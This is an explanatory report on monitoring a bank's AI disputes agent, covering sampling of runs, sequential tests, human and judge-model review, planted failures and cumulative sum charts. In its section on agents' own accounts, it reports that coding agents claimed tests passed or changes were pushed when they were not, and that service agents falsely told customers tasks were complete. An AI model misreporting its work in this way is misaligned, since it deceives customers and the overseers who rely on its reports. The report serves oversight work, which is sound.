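For irreversible actions, the bank can review every run in a group instead of a sample. Suppose 1% of runs, or 400 a month, involve a refund of £1,000 or more. The bank reviews all of these and spends its other 400 reviews on a random sample of the rest. The agent still misdirects four refunds a month on average, and the effect of this change depends on how many of those are large.

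| Share of misdirected refunds that are large | Large ones per month | Chance of reviewing at least one misdirected refund in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no more often than small ones) | 0.04 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 35% |
| 25% | 1 | 64% |
| 50% | 2 | 87% |

If large refunds are misdirected no more often than small ones, the threshold doesn't improve the chance of finding an error, but it does ensure that someone looks at the errors that would cost a customer most. If large refunds are riskier, perhaps because they use a different payment route, the threshold makes finding an error much more likely. It also leaves only 400 reviews for ordinary disputes, which widens the margin of error on the common omission from about 1.5 points to 2.1.

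Examiners have used such thresholds for decades. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Sampling* (1995), from the agency that then regulated US savings institutions, lists a minimum dollar cut-off among its non-random methods. The agency's *Sampling Program* (2002) also allows selection in proportion to dollar value and adds a sample that examiners choose by judgement. Under proportional selection, a £6,400 refund would be a hundred times as likely to be reviewed as the £64 refund for the lamp. Refunds just below the threshold would then have a chance of review, but those above it would no longer be certain to get one.

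### Picking the runs that look troubled

The bank could also look for signs of trouble in the traces. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested this on tau-bench, the benchmark of airline and retail service agents. Their program, which doesn't need to call a language model, looks for patterns such as customers rephrasing a request, near-identical replies, failed tool calls and loops. Three annotators judged whether each trace gave a developer something to act on, without knowing how it had been chosen. They said yes for 82 of the 100 traces chosen using these patterns, 74 of 100 chosen because the customer had sent at least ten messages, and 54 of 100 chosen at random.

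For a quality team, the breakdown is less favorable to the signals, which picked 52 runs that had failed their task, while the crude length filter picked 70 and random selection picked 37. Looking for runs that are useful to developers is different from looking for failures that harm customers. Neither the signals nor the length filter is likely to find the common omission, because a customer who is never told that the refund is temporary has no reason to rephrase or prolong the conversation.

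hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a practitioner's guide, warns about similar gaps. Selecting by negative feedback misses problems that customers don't report, and selecting with a classifier favours problems it can already recognise. The guide recommends keeping some random traces in every batch. A regulated firm has another reason to do so: runs that someone picked for looking bad can't establish how often the agent fails. The OCC forbids its examiners to estimate a rate from items they chose by judgement, however many they reviewed.

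### Reviewing steps instead of whole runs

Reviewers spend most of their time on a run checking steps other than the payment. Suppose a full review takes fifteen minutes, checking only where the refund went takes one minute, and every run includes a refund. The bank could split its review time equally between 400 full runs and 6,000 refund steps. This would raise its monthly chance of finding a misdirected refund from 7.7% to about 47%.

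The reviewer sees less of each case, however, and can't tell from the refund step alone that the agent picked the wrong payment at the start. Sampling from a list of steps also can't select a missing disclosure, because it was never a step. And six steps from one run are not six independent pieces of evidence, since errors carry forward into later steps.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) shows a risk of using records to choose which steps to check. It covers outsourced model training, where an auditor repeats selected steps to check that the contractor did the work as agreed. In simulations, concentrating on steps with unusual measurements worked well when nearly every bad step produced them. When bad steps didn't produce them, this approach took more checks than picking steps uniformly, because the auditor spent effort on steps whose measurements didn't help identify bad ones.

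### Following up a finding

A finding should change what the bank reviews next. If a reviewer finds one cancelled-subscription dispute posted wrongly, the bank can review the other 26 from that day. If all are wrong, it has confirmed a sudden fault within hours. Following up a misdirected refund may not reveal a pattern, because the next one may have a different cause. The bank can follow up only if it keeps the traces of all 40,000 runs, not just those it planned to review.

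The follow-up sample covers only the suspicious group, so the bank must not simply add it to the original sample. In an OCC example, examiners check 31 loans from three sales channels and find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. If they want to know more about that channel, they draw a new sample from it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of agent runs that pass basic checks but contain a hidden failure, similarly targeted its second round of sampling at patterns found in the first. Reviewers confirmed 170 hidden failures in 1,030 traces, but because of the targeting, 17% is not an estimate of how common they are.

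Reviewers can adapt a sample and still get a valid estimate. Choi and colleagues first check a pilot sample of ten outputs from each group, then assign most of the remaining checks to groups where results varied. They count the pilot results directly and use the later random checks to estimate only the rest of each group. Pooling the two samples could bias the estimate, because the pilot results determined the size of the later sample.

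### Stopping when the answer is clear

In a sequential test, the number of runs to review depends on the results so far. After each run, the reviewer updates a score based on how much more likely that run's result is at an unacceptable failure rate than at an acceptable one. The reviewer stops when the score reaches an upper or lower boundary.

A sequential test can be set up to tell whether the agent omits the warning in 5% or 0.5% of runs, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each omission adds 2.30 to the score and each sound run subtracts 0.046. The test rejects the agent if the score reaches 2.94 and accepts it if the score falls to −2.94. Two omissions in the first 37 runs would be enough to reject it, and 64 sound runs from the start would be enough to accept it. On average the test would take about 50 runs if the rate is 5% and about 80 if it is 0.5%, while a fixed sample would take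 about 124. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing agents after changes, gives an example with a similar saving. Distinguishing a 90% pass rate from 80% takes about 109 trials with a fixed sample. A sequential test takes an average of 52 if the agent is sound and 34 if it has got worse.

The drawback is a less informative answer. An agent that omits the warning in 2% of runs could pass or fail, and the bank would learn little about its actual omission rate.

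Sequential tests remain valid when a team checks the results repeatedly, unlike ordinary margins of error and the rule of three. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes the usual mistake, in which a team watches a dashboard and launches the agent when the number looks good enough. If the team checks often enough, it will eventually catch a poor agent on a lucky streak. The paper offers a certificate that is valid whenever the team stops, provided past results don't make the next failure more likely than the assumed rate. Once issued, the certificate isn't withdrawn automatically, and in a test of the software it stayed in force through 340 consecutive failures.

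Reviewers can also decide when to stop by estimating the chance that the next run reveals a new kind of failure. A classic rough estimate is the share of reviewed runs whose kind of failure has appeared exactly once. If four of the bank's 800 runs contain such failures, about 0.5% of further runs should contain a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) replaces this estimate with an upper bound that holds no matter when the tester stops. The bound requires test cases drawn independently from an unchanging mix, which live traffic rarely provides for long.

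### Where the assumptions break

A random sample of last month's runs is unbiased even if failures cluster, because clustering doesn't change any run's chance of selection. Clustering matters when runs are sampled in groups, such as all the disputes from one afternoon or repeated attempts at the same test. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. A tester would learn far less about how the agent would do on new tasks from these 1,200 runs than from single runs on 1,200 different tasks.

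Clustering also makes forecasts less certain. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed how often self-driving test cars dropped out of autonomous mode. For two of the four companies, the monthly counts had two to three times the variance that independent events would produce. After they allowed for this extra variance, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement at Waymo from no change. If the bank's failures vary as much from month to month, the margins of error on its forecast for next month should be 40% to 70% wider.

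Multiplying failure rates is even more dangerous. Suppose a refund goes to the wrong account only if the agent picks that account and the payment tool fails to block it, and each failure happens once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, both happen in 1 run in 10,000, but if they always happen together, perhaps because the agent and the tool rely on the same outdated customer record, the rate is 1 in 100. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use the same reasoning to show that a limit on average rates doesn't limit the risk from a series of linked attempts.

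They also show that the same test results can support very different claims, depending on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. In their example, evaluators test an agent ten times on each of four stages of a dangerous task, and it fails every time. These results support a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts if any failure sends it back to the start, but within only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress. A bank should consider this difference when a fraudster can return to the same dispute with earlier false statements already on file.

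The agent may also change while the bank is collecting its sample. The OCC limits any conclusion to the period the sample came from, and Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired when the model, data or tools change. At 800 reviews a month, the 30,000 clean runs needed for the rare severe error would take 37 months. The bank's supplier will almost certainly update the model in that time, so in practice the bank can't make up for too small a sample by reviewing for longer.

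Finally, a failure may not show in the trace. Reviewer sensitivity is then zero, so reviewers have no chance of detecting the failure, whether they read 800 traces or 40,000. This could happen with the sudden fault if the changed tool posts the refund wrongly but reports success. Reviewers would find it within days only if they also checked the posting in the customer's account.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

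Some researchers use importance sampling to estimate how often rare failures happen. They generate outputs from a model altered to fail more often, then weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A failure that the alteration made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this method with 1,000 samples per harmful request, and its estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

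Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model. They stop its responses partway through, use the model's internal activity to judge which ones seem to be heading towards a failure, and shift the sampling effort to those.

Both approaches can be wrong without any obvious warning. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate can be highly unstable if the altered model seldom produces one important type of failure, even if it produces plenty of others. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that some search methods never find an input that triggers the rarest failures, so they return an estimate of zero.

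These methods require running the model thousands of times and often need access to its probabilities or internal activity, which a supplier may not provide. They estimate how often a model produces certain text, but whether a refund is misdirected also depends on the customer, the records and the payment tool. They may help with testing before launch, but they can't replace a review of what the agent did with real customers.

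### Does sampling fail for agents?

The boldest version of the claim comes from Galileo, which sells automated evaluation of every trace. In *The Hidden Cost of Sampling in Agent Observability*, Wells imagines a firm that captures 1% of the 340,000 requests its agent handles each week. Wells argues that agents take so many different paths that no run represents the others, and that sampling a representative one is a "category error".

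Random sampling requires a known chance of selection for each run. No single run has to be representative, just as no single voter has to be in an opinion poll. If 5% of runs lack a disclosure, the margin of error from 800 reviews is 1.5 percentage points, however differently the agent behaved in the other runs. In the article's example, a sample of 3,400 traces has a 97% chance of including a failure that affects 1 request in 1,000. For a failure that affects 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 3%. Wells is therefore right about rare failures, but because they are rare, which has little to do with the variety of agent behaviour. The same sample would be just as likely to miss equally rare mistakes by clerks.

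The article makes a stronger case against sampling fragments of runs. A mistake that is obvious from a whole conversation may not be visible in a single turn, so the bank should sample complete runs for most purposes. It should also decide what to store separately from what to review. Many monitoring systems save money by discarding most traces, which makes it impossible to follow up a finding. A bank can keep every trace even if people read only 2% of them.

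SiliconANGLE's *Eval engineering* (2026) describes several other vendors that still use sampling to contain costs or reserve expensive model-based evaluation for high-risk interactions, with Galileo as the exception. Checking every run solves the problem of rare errors only if the check is accurate. A checker with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 400 sound disputes in a month with four misdirected refunds.

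Sampling therefore fails for rare severe errors but works for common omissions. It also works for sudden faults, provided the bank reads its sample daily and the fault shows in what reviewers look at. For misdirected refunds, the bank would do better to have a simple program compare the destination account with the customer's own on every refund, and to keep its 800 reviews for failures that take judgement to recognise.

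## Reviewing the chosen runs with people and judge models

Once the bank has picked its 800 runs, someone has to find any failures among them. The sample-size calculations assumed that reviewers catch every failure or, in the cautious version, three in four. The few studies of people reading agent traces suggest that reviewers may catch fewer than that. Judge models can grade all 40,000 runs, but they also make mistakes, and the bank has to measure how often.

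### What the reviewer needs

To review the lamp dispute properly, a person needs the full trace, including the contents of every tool call and result, and the bank's policy as it stood that day. They also need the ledger entry, the dispute record, the claim and the letter, because a tool's reply is only a message about what the tool did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people using an agent that operates a web browser. In one session, the agent's log recorded three items added to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two. A bank reviewer who never opened the ledger could miss the sudden fault in the same way.

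*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, includes a review protocol that a bank could adapt. Two reviewers get the same file and work alone until both have answered six fixed questions. They judge each action by the information and policy the agent had at that moment, count only the customer's own words as consent, and answer "Unsure" when the record doesn't settle a question. Two of the benchmark's authors tried this on ten cases and agreed with each other on all 60 answers, and with an AI reviewer whose labels they hadn't seen. Ten cases is a small sample, and people who helped write a benchmark probably understand its questions better than a new recruit would.

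For the disputes agent, the questions might run in this order:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Which payment did the customer dispute, and why? | The customer's messages, the list of payments |
| Did the right amount reach the customer's own account? | The ledger |
| Do the dispute record and the claim match what the customer said? | The case system, the filed claim |
| Did the agent warn that the refund was temporary, and early enough? | The agent's messages and their times |
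| Did the customer agree to the claim? | The customer's own words |
| Do the agent's statements match the records? | Messages compared with the ledger and case system |
| Did the agent change anything else? | The full list of tool calls |

The first three questions make the reviewer work out what should have happened and what actually happened before reading the agent's explanation. This order is inferred from the mistakes reviewers make, so the bank should test it on its own staff.

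Judging the agent by what it knew at the time is fair, but it can hide harm to the customer. During the sudden fault, the agent may do everything correctly while the tool posts the refund wrongly. The reviewer should record separately whether the agent made a mistake and whether the customer got the right result. The bank should also report the "Unsure" answers instead of forcing them into a pass or a fail. If reviewers fail 5% of runs and can't decide about another 3%, the failure rate they have found is between 5% and 8%.

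### The agent's own account

Many agents finish with a summary of what they did, and a reviewer short of time will be tempted to start there. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the tool-call logs from 5,115 sessions of real developers working with coding agents. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims. But a thin summary was little indication of trouble, because summaries of sessions whose code the developer later changed or removed left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than the others did.

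Some of the claims were unsupported. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. When agents departed from their original plan, their summaries tended to resemble that plan more than the work they had done. If this tendency carries over to customer service, a disputes agent that planned to give the warning and then skipped it might still list the warning in its case note.

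Customer-service agents do make false claims of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. In 616 of them, the agent told the simulated customer that it had completed something, such as a refund, when the database showed that the task had failed. These runs made up 45% of failures on the airline tasks and 47% on the retail tasks, but only 3% on the telecommunications tasks, where the customer could check the result independently, though the difference may have other causes as well. A bank customer can check whether £64 has arrived, but can't see whether the agent filed the claim correctly.

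So a case note is best treated as a list of claims for the reviewer to check.

### How many errors people find

The most relevant experiment is again by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all with some experience of agents, judged whether an agent had answered research questions correctly. Each reviewed eight finished runs, four with an ordinary trace display and four with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked them to evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of runs correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, and took just under four minutes per run. With each display, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers and caught the other 13, a sensitivity of about 54%.

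The study was small, and the participants weren't trained reviewers with a bank's checklist. They also knew that errors were likely. A reviewer who finds a fault in only one dispute in twenty, or one in a thousand, may well check less carefully.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a new visual display of what a coding agent did, which the tool's developers tested themselves. People answered questions about ten traces from real coding sessions. They got 95% right with the display and 76% with the coding agent's own logs. The questions asked them to understand part of a trace and locate errors in it. A good diagram probably helps more with that than with deciding whether a finished job is right.

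Neither experiment involved bank staff or card disputes, and both figures are better read as a warning than as an estimate for the bank.

Experts who annotate traces for research take much longer than four minutes. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts identified the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures in systems of cooperating agents. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked every error in 148 long traces, which averaged almost six errors each. A first pass took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and four rounds of verification brought the total to about two hours. Even then, the annotators didn't check facts outside the trace.

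The bank's 800 reviews a month would take 53 hours at four minutes per run and 1,600 hours at two hours per run. Reviews of short disputes with a fixed checklist should fall well towards the lower end of that range, though opening the ledger and the case system will make a review longer.

### How often reviewers agree

Raw agreement between reviewers can be misleading when failures are uncommon. Two reviewers who each fail 5% of runs at random will agree on about 90% of runs. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

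Reviewers agree more about whether something went wrong than about where. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), six annotators read 18 traces of models reasoning through questions. These traces are simpler than agent runs because they contain no actions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but 43% on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when choices one step apart counted as a match.

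Agreement also depends on how well the reviewers have defined their categories. Three experts labelled 15 traces with MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, and reached a kappa of 0.88 after refining the categories over several rounds. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled failures in a similar type of system and reached only 0.40 on one question, whether agents had grounded their statements. A bank should calculate agreement for each question on its checklist and rewrite those on which reviewers disagree. Reviewers will probably agree less on "Did the agent explain the refund clearly?" than on "Did the agent state that the bank may take the refund back?"

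*TRAIL* bases its claim of high agreement on the fact that reviewers revised only about 5% of the steps they checked. But they were checking a colleague's labels, and it is easier to leave a label alone than to choose the same one independently. A bank will have the same problem if its second reviewer can see the first reviewer's verdict.

The rate at which two reviewers disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If they give different verdicts on 14% of runs, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 7%. Agreement does not show that they are accurate, because both may have missed the same thing.

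### Deference to a plausible result

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, affects reviews after the fact as well as live supervision. In an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, which may explain some of the gap.

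Errors are especially hard to spot when the agent fills a gap with a sensible guess. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed. Picking the £46 payment instead of the £64 one in the lamp dispute would be this kind of error.

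In the final experiment, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary display. One possible reason is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own trace, so any error in the trace also made the tick wrong. A bank that builds a review screen should calculate any ticks from the ledger and the case system instead. It could also require reviewers to point to a specific message or ledger entry before they pass a question, so that a pass takes as much work as a fail.

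### What judge models catch

A judge model receives a trace, instructions and usually a checklist, and returns a verdict with reasons. In CXBench, a benchmark of regulated customer service, the judge must identify the requirement behind each finding and the evidence for it in the trace. Of the benchmark's 466 false passes, 329 failed only because of the judge's verdict, with no fixed rule to support it.

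Yu and colleagues tuned this judge against one expert's verdicts on 120 runs. The judge failed 83 of the 93 runs the expert failed, a sensitivity of 89.25%. It also failed 4 of the 27 runs the expert passed, a false alarm rate of 14.8%. It may do worse on new runs, especially from other agents, because all 120 came from a single agent.

Other judges have done much worse. Advani tested five on the false claims of success described above, with instructions that included checklists and step-by-step review. None had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full specification of what the agent was supposed to do. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished the job. They were older models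 such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

Judges can also be too harsh. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked a small open model whether airline and retail agents had succeeded, without giving it any examples. It called 99% of runs failures. Because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, a judge like this would be right about 90% of the time but useless for telling good runs from bad ones. A firm buying a judge based on its accuracy should ask for its sensitivity and false alarm rate separately.

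Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the opposite bias when they used a model to check agents' claims against the log. The model accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. The model caught 26 of the 63 unsupported claims, a sensitivity of 41%, and rejected 7 of the 36 supported ones. The researchers published this result and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, which is a good example to follow.

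These results differ partly because the judges were checking for different things. A judge can check for a missing disclosure by reading what the agent wrote. Whether a refund reached the right account is recorded in a database, and the judge may be given only the agent's messages and the tools' replies. The bank should use a judge to check the wording of the warning and a program that reads the ledger to check the refund.

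Programs simpler than a judge model can sometimes help choose which runs people read. Advani trained a classifier on the words in each trace, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. For the same number of runs sent to people, it found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. But it needed labelled failures to learn from, and a new version of the agent may phrase things differently. Naagarajan and Streif used the agent's internal activity instead and reached 0.79, but a bank that rents its model usually can't access that activity. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for review rather than to replace review, because most of its alarms will be false when failures are rare.

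Changing the judge can change the results even if the agent stays the same. When Yu and colleagues regraded 720 runs with a newer model, the overall share that passed both checks barely moved, from 13.9% to 14.7%, but for one agent it rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. The two judges reached the same final verdict on the process in 92% of runs, including runs that both judges failed because of the same fixed rule. A bank that replaces or updates its judge should regrade some old runs with the new one before it compares this month's failure rate with last month's.

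### Finding the step that went wrong

Engineers repairing the agent also want to know where a run went wrong, and judge models are worse at identifying this. In 2025, the best methods that Zhang and colleagues tested named the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in 14.2%. On *TRAIL*, the best model scored 11% for correctly identifying both the type and location of errors.

Newer methods do better, though researchers have tested them on different tasks and often scored them less strictly. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) named the critical step or one of the three before it in 50.2% of cases, and a step within five in either direction in 72.8%. Getting that close is useful in a run of a hundred steps but not in the lamp dispute, which has only six tool calls.

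A method can score well at locating errors without understanding the trace. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule which always names the last step was right for 67% to 96% of the failures they looked at. In most of their own failing runs, the agent had given up, and the convention was to label that point as the error. They also replayed each run to find the earliest database change that put the correct result out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step, and on those the rule did little better than chance. A vendor's figure for locating errors therefore means little unless the vendor compares it with this rule.

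Judges can be fairly good at naming the type of failure once they know a run has failed. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a validation in which the judge for MAST matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Its own check found 87.5% agreement on the main label, but it applied the judge only to failed runs, so it did not measure false alarms on sound ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found off-the-shelf models unreliable at assigning detailed error labels to whole debates between agents. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three judges given the same response and the correct answer sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong.

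People also often disagree about which step went wrong, so the bank should calculate its failure rate from the verdicts on whole runs and give the suspected step to the engineers as a lead to investigate.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

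true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The CXBench judge would flag 14.8% of runs even if the agent made no mistakes. If the judge flags 20% of the bank's runs, the estimated true error rate is (0.20 − 0.148) / (0.8925 − 0.148), or about 7%.

The next table applies the same error rates to the common omission, in which 2,000 of the 40,000 runs lack the warning.

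| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning missing | 1,785 | 215 | 2,000 |
| Warning given | 5,630 | 32,370 | 38,000 |
| Total | 7,415 | 32,585 | 40,000 |

The judge flags 18.5% of runs, but only about a quarter of those runs actually failed. The correction still recovers the true failure rate of 5% if the bank knows the judge's error rates precisely, which it doesn't. The judge wrongly flagged four of 27 sound runs, which is compatible with a false alarm rate from about 6% to 32%. If the judge flags 20% of runs, the true failure rate is about 17% if the false alarm rate is 6%, but zero if it is 20%. To know the false alarm rate to within one percentage point, the bank would have to test the judge on about 4,800 runs known to be sound.

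The correction also works badly for a weak judge, because the denominator becomes small. A one-point error in the flagged rate changes the estimate by 1.3 points with the CXBench judge, but would change it by 4.6 points with the model that checked claims against logs. A negative estimate is a sign that the judge behaves differently on the bank's traffic than it did in testing.

The correction doesn't work for the rare severe error. Four misdirected refunds a month would add three or four real flags to about 5,900 false ones, and chance alone moves the number of false flags by up to about 140 in either direction from month to month. Grading every run doesn't help, because more runs bring more false alarms. The bank would learn the number of misdirected refunds only if people checked the flagged runs. At fifteen minutes each, that would take more than 1,800 hours a month, compared with 200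 hours for the usual 800 reviews. For half of the flags to be real, the judge's false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000.

Estimates from human reviewers need the same correction. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants using the ordinary display rejected 2 of the 24 correct answers. Reviewers with that false alarm rate and a sensitivity of 54% would report that 10.6% of runs lacked the warning when the true figure was 5%.

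### Planting known failures

The bank can measure sensitivity by planting failures in the review queue. It copies the trace of a sound run, introduces a failure and mixes the copy in with the real reviews. Someone can imitate the common omission by deleting the warning and any later message that refers to it. They can imitate a misdirected refund by changing the account number in the tool call and in the copied ledger entry. Reviewers should know that the bank does this, but not which runs it has altered. The bank must keep planted runs out of the failure statistics and the live customer records.

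If reviewers find 45 of 60 planted omissions, their sensitivity is 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The bank should calculate sensitivity separately for each type of failure, because a reviewer who notices every missing warning may never check account numbers. Planting failures is also the only practical way to measure how well reviewers spot misdirected refunds, because the random sample contains only about one a year.

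Planted failures are likely to be easier to find than real ones. A deleted sentence may leave an awkward gap in the conversation, and whoever plants the failures can only plant the kinds they have thought of. The bank should therefore add real failures found in other ways, such as through complaints or account reconciliation. Those are also biased, because they include only failures that somebody noticed.

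The same set can test a judge model at much lower cost, because the judge can grade thousands of altered traces. The bank should also make harmless edits to sound traces, such as rewording a greeting, and check whether the judge flags them more often than the originals. If it does, the judge is partly reacting to signs of editing, and it catches a smaller share of real omissions than the test suggests.

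To measure false alarms, the bank needs runs it knows to be sound rather than planted failures, for example runs that two careful reviewers passed independently.

### Combining people and judges

The bank can avoid most of these difficulties by using the judge to sort the runs and people to decide. The judge grades all 40,000 runs, and reviewers read a random 400 of those it flagged and a random 400 of those it passed. The bank then weights the two groups' results, as in any stratified sample.

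With the numbers in the table, reviewers who make no mistakes would find the warning missing in about 24% of the flagged runs and 0.7% of the others. Flagged runs make up 18.5% of the total, so the estimate for all runs is 0.185 × 24% + 0.815 × 0.7%, or about 5%. The margin of error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.5 for a plain random sample of 800 runs. The bank would have to review about 1,800 runs in a plain random sample to get the same precision. The calculation doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or false alarm rate, so it remains valid if these change, although a worse judge would widen the margin of error.

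The bank shouldn't review only the flagged runs, because it would then never learn of the roughly 215 runs a month that the judge passes even though the warning is missing. Reviewers will find only two or three of these in their sample of 400, but each represents about 80 others. Reviewers also shouldn't know whether the judge flagged or passed a run, or they may defer to the judge as readily as they do to the agent.

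Any mistakes the reviewers make carry over into the estimate, however good the judge is. The bank can correct for these mistakes using the results from its planted failures.

This arrangement raises the monthly chance of reviewing at least one misdirected refund from 7.7% to about 18%, which is still far too low to rely on. The 18% figure assumes that the judge recognises misdirected refunds as well as it recognises other failures.

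The judge is more useful for the sudden fault, as long as it has access to the ledger. On a normal day it would flag about 5 of the 27 disputes over cancelled subscriptions, nearly all of them false alarms. On the first day of the fault it would flag about 24. A reviewer who opened two or three of those that afternoon could confirm that the refunds were posting wrongly.

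## Studying the record after the fact

A quality team that reads 800 traces a month sees only what happened inside those runs. Retrospective monitoring lets the bank also learn about its agent from logs and statistics covering all 40,000 runs, and from records that build up elsewhere, such as customer complaints, claims contested by shops, staff corrections to postings, and account reconciliations. Firms have often done this monthly, but it can be done more frequently.

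### What later records reveal

A reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as the refunds in the agent's traces and the postings in the ledger. A program can compare all 40,000 overnight.

Complaints are slower, because the customer has to notice a problem first. A customer who wasn't told that the refund was temporary may find out only when the bank takes it back, perhaps 45 days later. By then the agent will have omitted the warning about 3,000 more times. Because the omission is so common, the bank will learn of it much sooner from its review sample.

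Complaints can also reveal failures that nobody defined in advance. In the case where the collections agent took a customer's temporary refund and left her overdrawn, a reviewer could pass both agents' traces, but the customer will still phone the bank about the fee. Later records also show what harm an error caused, and they cover real customers, who do things that test designers don't think of.

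Once the bank knows about the sudden fault, the full records also help it find everyone affected and correct the errors. Its 2% sample contains about 11 of the 560 wrong postings, while a search of the full records for cancelled-subscription disputes since day 10 returns all of them.

How often to review an AI agent's records is unsettled. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the right interval among the open questions. It also reports that the correct answers needed to judge a live system are often late, expensive or never available. A bank can at least calculate the cost of waiting.

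### Harm before detection

Detection delay is the time from a failure to the moment someone able to act knows of it. For a fault that continues until someone stops it:

harm before detection = failures per day × detection delay × loss per failure

The sudden fault affects about 27 disputes a day. Suppose each one costs £20 to correct and compensate. By the time of a month-end review, 21 days after the fault begins, the fault has caused about 560 wrong postings and £11,200 of harm. A daily review that finds the fault on the first day limits this to about 27 postings and £540. If nobody reads the monthly report for another week, the agent makes about 190 more wrong postings.

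The bank can also use the formula to set the interval. Its limit is 30 affected disputes, so at 27 disputes a day it has about 27 hours to find the fault. If the fault were in a kind of dispute ten times as common, it would have less than three hours.

The formula assumes that the loss per failure stays the same over time, which is roughly true of reversible harm. A wrong posting costs about as much to correct next week as tomorrow, although a customer who needs the money suffers in the meantime. When a refund goes to a stranger, the loss depends on whether the stranger has spent it. If the bank could recover the money nine times in ten on the first day but only twice in ten after a month, the expected loss on a £6,000 refund would grow from £600 to £4,800.

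Some harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. If the agent sends a confirmation letter with a customer's details to the wrong address, the bank can apologise and warn the customer but can't undo the disclosure. Only a control that stops the action before it takes effect can prevent this kind of harm.

### A cumulative sum chart

Daily figures vary by chance, so the bank needs a rule for telling a real change from noise. A cumulative sum chart, which comes from factory quality control, adds up small excesses over several days. Suppose that one customer a day, on average, complains about a refund for a cancelled subscription, and that the sudden fault raises this to four. The chart works as follows:

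1. Choose a reference value between the normal and the faulty rate, here 2.
2. Each day, add that day's complaints to a running total and subtract 2.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, for example 4.

The total on day t is S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 2), where x(t) is the number of complaints that day. Suppose the total is zero on day 6. Customers make 1, 0 and 2 complaints on days 7 to 9, and the total stays at zero. They then make 3, 4 and 4 on days 10 to 12. The total rises to 1, 3 and 5, and the alarm sounds on day 12.

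The threshold determines the trade-off between speed and false alarms. The table assumes that complaints arrive independently, that customers complain on the day of the error, and that the bank keeps a separate chart for each of its 20 kinds of dispute.

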